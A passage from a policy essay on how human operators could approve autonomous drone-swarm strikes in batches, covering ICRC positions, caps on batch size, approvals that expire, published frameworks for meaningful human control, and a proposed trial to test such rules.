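Even a perfect definition of a group wouldn't limit its size. Since 2021, the ICRC has proposed that states ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limit the rest. The limits would cover the types of target, the duration and area of use, the situation, and the "scale of use". Scale would naturally include the number of strikes one activation can lead to, but the ICRC's position includes no figure. A time limit is a poor substitute for a limit on strikes, because a swarm can strike ten vehicles in a minute.

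Governments have already accepted a weak form of the idea. Under the experts' 2023 consensus report, states should, when necessary, limit the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation. Each state decides when a limit is necessary and what it should be, which is why countries with positions as different as Austria's and Russia's could agree to this wording.

In September, states argued about who picks the targets in a group and how long that choice stays valid, so we can only infer indirectly who would support a fixed maximum number of targets. Ireland and Brazil, which worried about old assessments, might accept one as a further safeguard. Russia presumably wouldn't, since it opposes any new restrictions. States that share Czechia's concerns would at least want an exception for air defence, where a limit of ten could leave a ship unprotected against an eleventh missile. Even the campaign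 group Article 36, which insists on control over individual attacks, preferred not to fix a number.

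## Which strikes could share one approval, and how many?

Neither the US directive nor the Geneva text specifies which strikes a person may approve together, so whoever designs the swarm or writes its operating rules must decide. They could batch only similar targets, exclude doubtful ones, limit the size of each batch, make approvals expire, and not count silence as approval.

### Similar targets together, doubtful ones apart

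An operator works faster when every target raises the same questions. If the same type of camera has photographed nine vehicles in open ground within the last minute, she has to check whether each one is an enemy armoured vehicle and whether anyone is near it. A batch could therefore be limited to targets of one type, in similar surroundings, with evidence of similar quality. If she notices a fault in the target profile while checking one vehicle, she knows to doubt the rest.

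Grouping strikes causes delay because drones don't find targets in a convenient order. The software has to wait until drones find more tanks before presenting the first one for approval, or present it alone.

A more serious problem is that the software sorts the targets. If it mistakes a combine harvester for a tank, it will also group the harvester with the tanks, where the operator expects another tank. Designers can reduce this risk by sorting on facts that don't depend on recognizing the object, such as the age of the picture and the distance to the nearest building on the map. A harvester beside a barn would then at least be kept out of the group of targets in open fields.

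A second rule would require a separate review for any target near civilians or with weak identification, such as the truck, which has a match score of only 0.70 and stands beside a house. The most important facts about such a target may not be visible in the image. In a village, this rule would leave almost nothing to approve jointly. That would burden a commander, but a village is also where joint approval is hardest to defend.

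Removing the doubtful targets from the batch could make people careless about the others. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, reports that people monitor a system less closely the more reliable they think it is. An operator who knows the software has removed the hard cases may assume the rest are safe to strike. But the software can remove only the cases it flags as doubtful. If a family is sheltering under trees beside one of the tanks, and neither the map nor the camera shows them, that tank stays in the batch.

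### A cap derived from the clock

Turned round, the earlier formula for time per target gives the largest batch that leaves enough time for each one:

n ≤ (T − o) / s

Here s is the time needed to review each target, T is still the deadline, and o is still the time for an overview of the set. With a deadline of 90 seconds and a 15-second overview, the operator has 75 seconds to review individual targets. If each target needs 15 seconds, the batch can hold five. At 10 seconds it can hold seven, and at 30 seconds only two. The overview takes less time for a smaller set, but that makes little difference here. If it takes five seconds plus one for each target, the limit is (90 − 5) / (15 + 1), which still rounds down to five.

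So the cap depends heavily on the 15 seconds, which is an assumption. That time could be divided into three seconds to find the vehicle in the picture, four to recognize its type, five to look over the surroundings and three to compare its position with the no-strike list, but each of these figures is also a guess. It would be better to measure how many planted errors trained operators catch when they have 5, 10, 15 or 20 seconds, and to choose the point beyond which more time barely helps. The average time that operators take would be too short for many targets. The number of targets has to follow from the time each one needs, so a commander with ten targets and 75 seconds cannot conclude that 7.5 seconds each is enough.

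Even a well-measured figure is useful only if people spend the time on a check that can reveal the error. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each target checked only that the target was a man.

Some targets take longer to review than others, so a time budget makes more sense than a fixed count. Four tanks at 10 seconds each and one vehicle half hidden by a hedge at 35 seconds also fill the 75 seconds. If the truck needs a minute, there is time for only one tank at 15 seconds, which is another reason to review the truck separately.

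The ICRC suggests that limits on autonomous weapons could start from existing weapons treaties, and one of its examples is the exemption for munitions with fewer than ten submunitions. A similar limit of nine targets per approval would let all the armoured vehicles share one. But states adopted that rule to prevent indiscriminate effects over an area, so it isn't evidence of how many targets one person can examine.

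A cap on each batch also fails if the next batch arrives too soon. A full batch of five takes 90 seconds to review. If the swarm sends one every 45 seconds, the operator has 30 seconds left after each overview, or six seconds per target, which is less than the 7.5 seconds she had with ten targets and no cap. A designer could also evade the cap by showing two batches of five side by side. The cap should therefore cover everything awaiting her decision, and the clock for the next batch shouldn't start until she has finished the last.

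Even at that pace she could approve 200 strikes an hour. Her attention would probably fade well before the hour was up, so the rules would also have to limit how long she works without a break.

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini see a benefit in tying the pace of attacks to human thinking and reaction times, because many people fear that autonomous weapons will make war too fast for humans to follow. They also cite Gubrud and Altmann's proposal to have states keep records of each engagement, which a treaty body could request if it suspected illegal autonomous operation. If those records included the time an operator spent on each target, inspectors could check whether she got her 15 seconds.

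### Approval that expires

The ICRC warns that changes after an autonomous weapon is activated can invalidate the legal assessments people made beforehand, and that such changes become more likely as an operation covers a larger area or lasts longer. Information about a target, such as an image of a tank, goes out of date just as quickly when a person has approved the strike. An approval could therefore be made to expire after a set time.

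One way to set that time is to divide distance by speed. A tank that is 600 metres from the farmhouse and moving at 5 metres per second could reach it in 120 seconds. If the operator approved the strike because no civilians were near the tank, her approval should last at most 120 seconds, and less if people could walk towards the tank. The clock should start when she finishes looking at that vehicle, because by the time she approves a batch of five, a minute has passed since she looked at the first one.

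A drone can measure time without a radio link, so an approval still expires when a jammer blocks a veto. The main drawback is repeated work. An operator who has to renew the same nine approvals every two minutes may soon do it by reflex.

A fixed period is also only a rough guide to when the facts change, because some facts change much faster than others. A tank will still be a tank hours after the approval, but a child can climb onto a truck in ten seconds. The approval should therefore end early if the drone loses track of the vehicle or detects people near it. The fixed period would then limit the risk from changes that the drone misses.

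A strike should stop when its approval lapses, unless someone approves it again, and a batch that nobody has answered should not go ahead either. As a result, the attacker will miss some lawful strikes whenever the operator is busy. The best case for treating silence as approval is defence against a missile salvo, when nobody has time to answer. The case is much weaker for an attack on ground vehicles, because the attacker usually has more control over the timing.

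### Control that varies with the weapon

A fixed set of rules may be too strict for a ship's gun and too loose for a swarm over a town. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) make the required human control depend on the weapon and how it is used. They start from three things a human must do: prevent a malfunction from causing an unlawful attack, remain legally answerable, and ensure that a moral agent, not a machine, makes decisions about people's lives.

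They then propose "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works, including whether it attacks or defends, whether people planned the targets or the weapon found them, whether the targets contain people, and whether civilians are nearby. The "then" part sets one of the five levels in their ranking of human control. The default is the top two levels, where a person chooses the targets. Anything lower requires an exception that states have agreed on for that weapon and use.

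Besides the exception for targets that humans chose during planning, two of the exceptions Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest are relevant to approving strikes in batches. Having a human approve targets that a program selects (level three) could be enough in places such as deserts or the high seas, if no civilians are there. Veto power (level four) could be enough only for purely defensive systems that fire only at objects. They add that people are more prone to trust a machine too much when they can only override it.

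Nearly every factor counts against an exception for the farmland batch. The strikes are offensive, the swarm has just found the targets, there are crews in the vehicles and a farmhouse nearby, and the drones operate as a swarm. Amoroso and Tamburrini don't discuss approval screens for batches, but it follows that the operator would have to choose the targets rather than approve a finished list. On a screen, the difference could be whether the ten boxes start ticked or empty. If they start empty, any vehicle she doesn't get to won't be struck. A hurried operator can still tick all ten without looking, so starting with empty boxes works best together with the cap.

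Their scheme allows more strikes per approval than the cap does. They consider a salvo of missiles that divide the targets among themselves after an order such as "Destroy that specific line of enemy tanks". They rate this at the highest level of control because a human identified the tanks beforehand and defined the mission precisely. If the operator had found the nine vehicles in a column herself, one order could presumably cover them all. They don't give the same rating to a missile that searches an area for targets, because the weapon then appears to select which vehicle to hit.

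The practical weakness is that exceptions depend on international agreement, which states rarely reach on this subject. Until states agreed, even a well-tested procedure for approving swarm strikes in batches would fall under the default.

### Trading one limit against another

Boulanin and colleagues divide human control into three kinds. People can limit the weapon, for example by restricting which types of target it can attack and where and how long it operates. They can control the surroundings, for example by keeping civilians out. And they can supervise the weapon and intervene. Boulanin and colleagues expect most uses to need all three, but when one is weak the others have to be stronger. In a naval defence against many missiles, for instance, nobody can supervise fast enough, so the limits on the weapon and its surroundings have to be stricter.

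This suggests that the cap on batch size should vary with the surroundings and the target profile. As an invented example, a reviewer might need five seconds per target in an empty desert with a profile that fits only tanks, so 75 seconds would be enough for fifteen targets. On farmland with people about, the same 75 seconds might cover three. Boulanin and colleagues propose no limit on batch size, and they stress that controlling the surroundings doesn't relieve anyone of the duty to make the legal judgements.

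Boulanin and colleagues disagree in part with Amoroso and Tamburrini about choosing and approving. They treat both as possible forms of direct human control, provided that the human thinks adequately about the specific target. If she only rubber-stamps the machine's calculation, the weapon may be autonomous in effect, whichever button she presses. Whether she thought adequately about the target is the better test of what happened in a given attack. But no screen can guarantee adequate thought, while empty boxes are easy to build and inspect.

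The ICRC would set stricter limits, allowing autonomous weapons to strike only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where there are no civilians. If these limits applied to batches, one approval could cover the nine armoured vehicles as long as the approved area excluded the farmhouse and its surroundings, but it could never cover the truck. The ICRC doesn't apply these limits to targets that a human has chosen, so imposing them on every accepted list would go further than the ICRC does.

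One person can't effectively watch the targets, the surroundings and the machines at the same time, according to research by Murphy and Burke that Boulanin and colleagues cite. Murphy and Burke's formula is one person per vehicle, one per payload, and a safety officer. For twelve drones with one warhead each, that makes 25 people, which would defeat the purpose of a swarm. Requiring separate people to watch the targets and the surroundings would be more realistic.

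### The ten strikes under these rules

With the truck set aside, nine armoured vehicles remain. A cap of five splits them into a group of five in one field and a group of four in the next. One operator needs 90 seconds for the first group and 75 for the second, 165 seconds in all. Under the original deadline, she would have finished all ten vehicles in 90 seconds.

The military objection is that the vehicles keep moving while the operator approves strikes. Suppose nine vehicles will reach a wood in 120 seconds. A single operator can approve only the first five strikes in that time, so four vehicles escape. If she finishes both groups before any drone attacks, all nine will be in the wood, and her observation of the first vehicle will have expired 15 seconds before she approves the last strike.

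Two operators working at the same time can finish reviewing both groups within 90 seconds. That leaves 30 seconds for the strikes, so at 25 metres per second the drones must already be within 750 metres of their targets. They can fly there during the review, since moving closer doesn't require permission to strike. A third person should watch the map for people leaving the farmhouse and for dangers that arise only from the strikes in combination, because neither operator sees all nine strikes in detail.

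The drones' battery life is less of an obstacle to reviewing the vehicles than to reviewing the truck. If each drone can stay in the air for eight more minutes, a 90-second review uses about a fifth of that time. Taking five minutes to find out who owns the truck would use more than half, so the commander might have to send a fresh drone. The truck may also drive off in the meantime.

An enemy who learned the rules could adapt by moving in larger groups or parking beside houses. Larger groups increase the number of reviewers an attacker needs. Parking beside houses is harder to counter, because it exploits the separate review that protects the family in the farmhouse.

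### A trial of the rules

Boulanin and colleagues recommend user trials before a force acquires a weapon, to check whether human control works in practice as the designers planned. For batch rules, a trial could extend the simple test of joint against separate decisions to four groups of trained operators. One group would decide on targets separately, with 15 seconds for each. Another would get batches of ten, with 90 seconds per batch. A third would follow the rules, with capped batches and separate review of doubtful targets. The fourth would get batches of ten but as much total time as the third. If the fourth group did as well as the third, the benefit would come from the extra time, and the cap would be just a clumsy way of providing it.

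The experimenters would plant several kinds of error: a harvester among the tanks, a profile that also fits friendly vehicles, two entries for one tank, and people who appear after approval. As in the simpler test, they would also count the correct strikes that each group refused, since an operator who rejects everything catches every error. Batches should arrive one after another, in sessions long enough for operators to tire.

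Errors should also be rare, because people who expect one in every batch look harder than they would in war, but rare errors make the trial large. Suppose operators who decide separately catch 90% of errors, and the rules count as preserving scrutiny if they lower that rate by less than five percentage points. By a standard calculation, each group needs about 565 planted errors for an 80% chance of confirming that the rules pass if they are just as good as separate decisions. If one target in fifty is wrong, each group has to judge about 28,000 targets. At 15 seconds per target, that takes each group roughly 118 hours, or two hours each for 60 people. The true requirement would be higher, because one person's mistakes tend to resemble one another.

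The experimenters should report results for clear and doubtful targets separately. If separate review helped operators catch the farmer's truck but made them miss more harvesters among the tanks, the total number of errors could look unchanged even though more of them were now in the batch.
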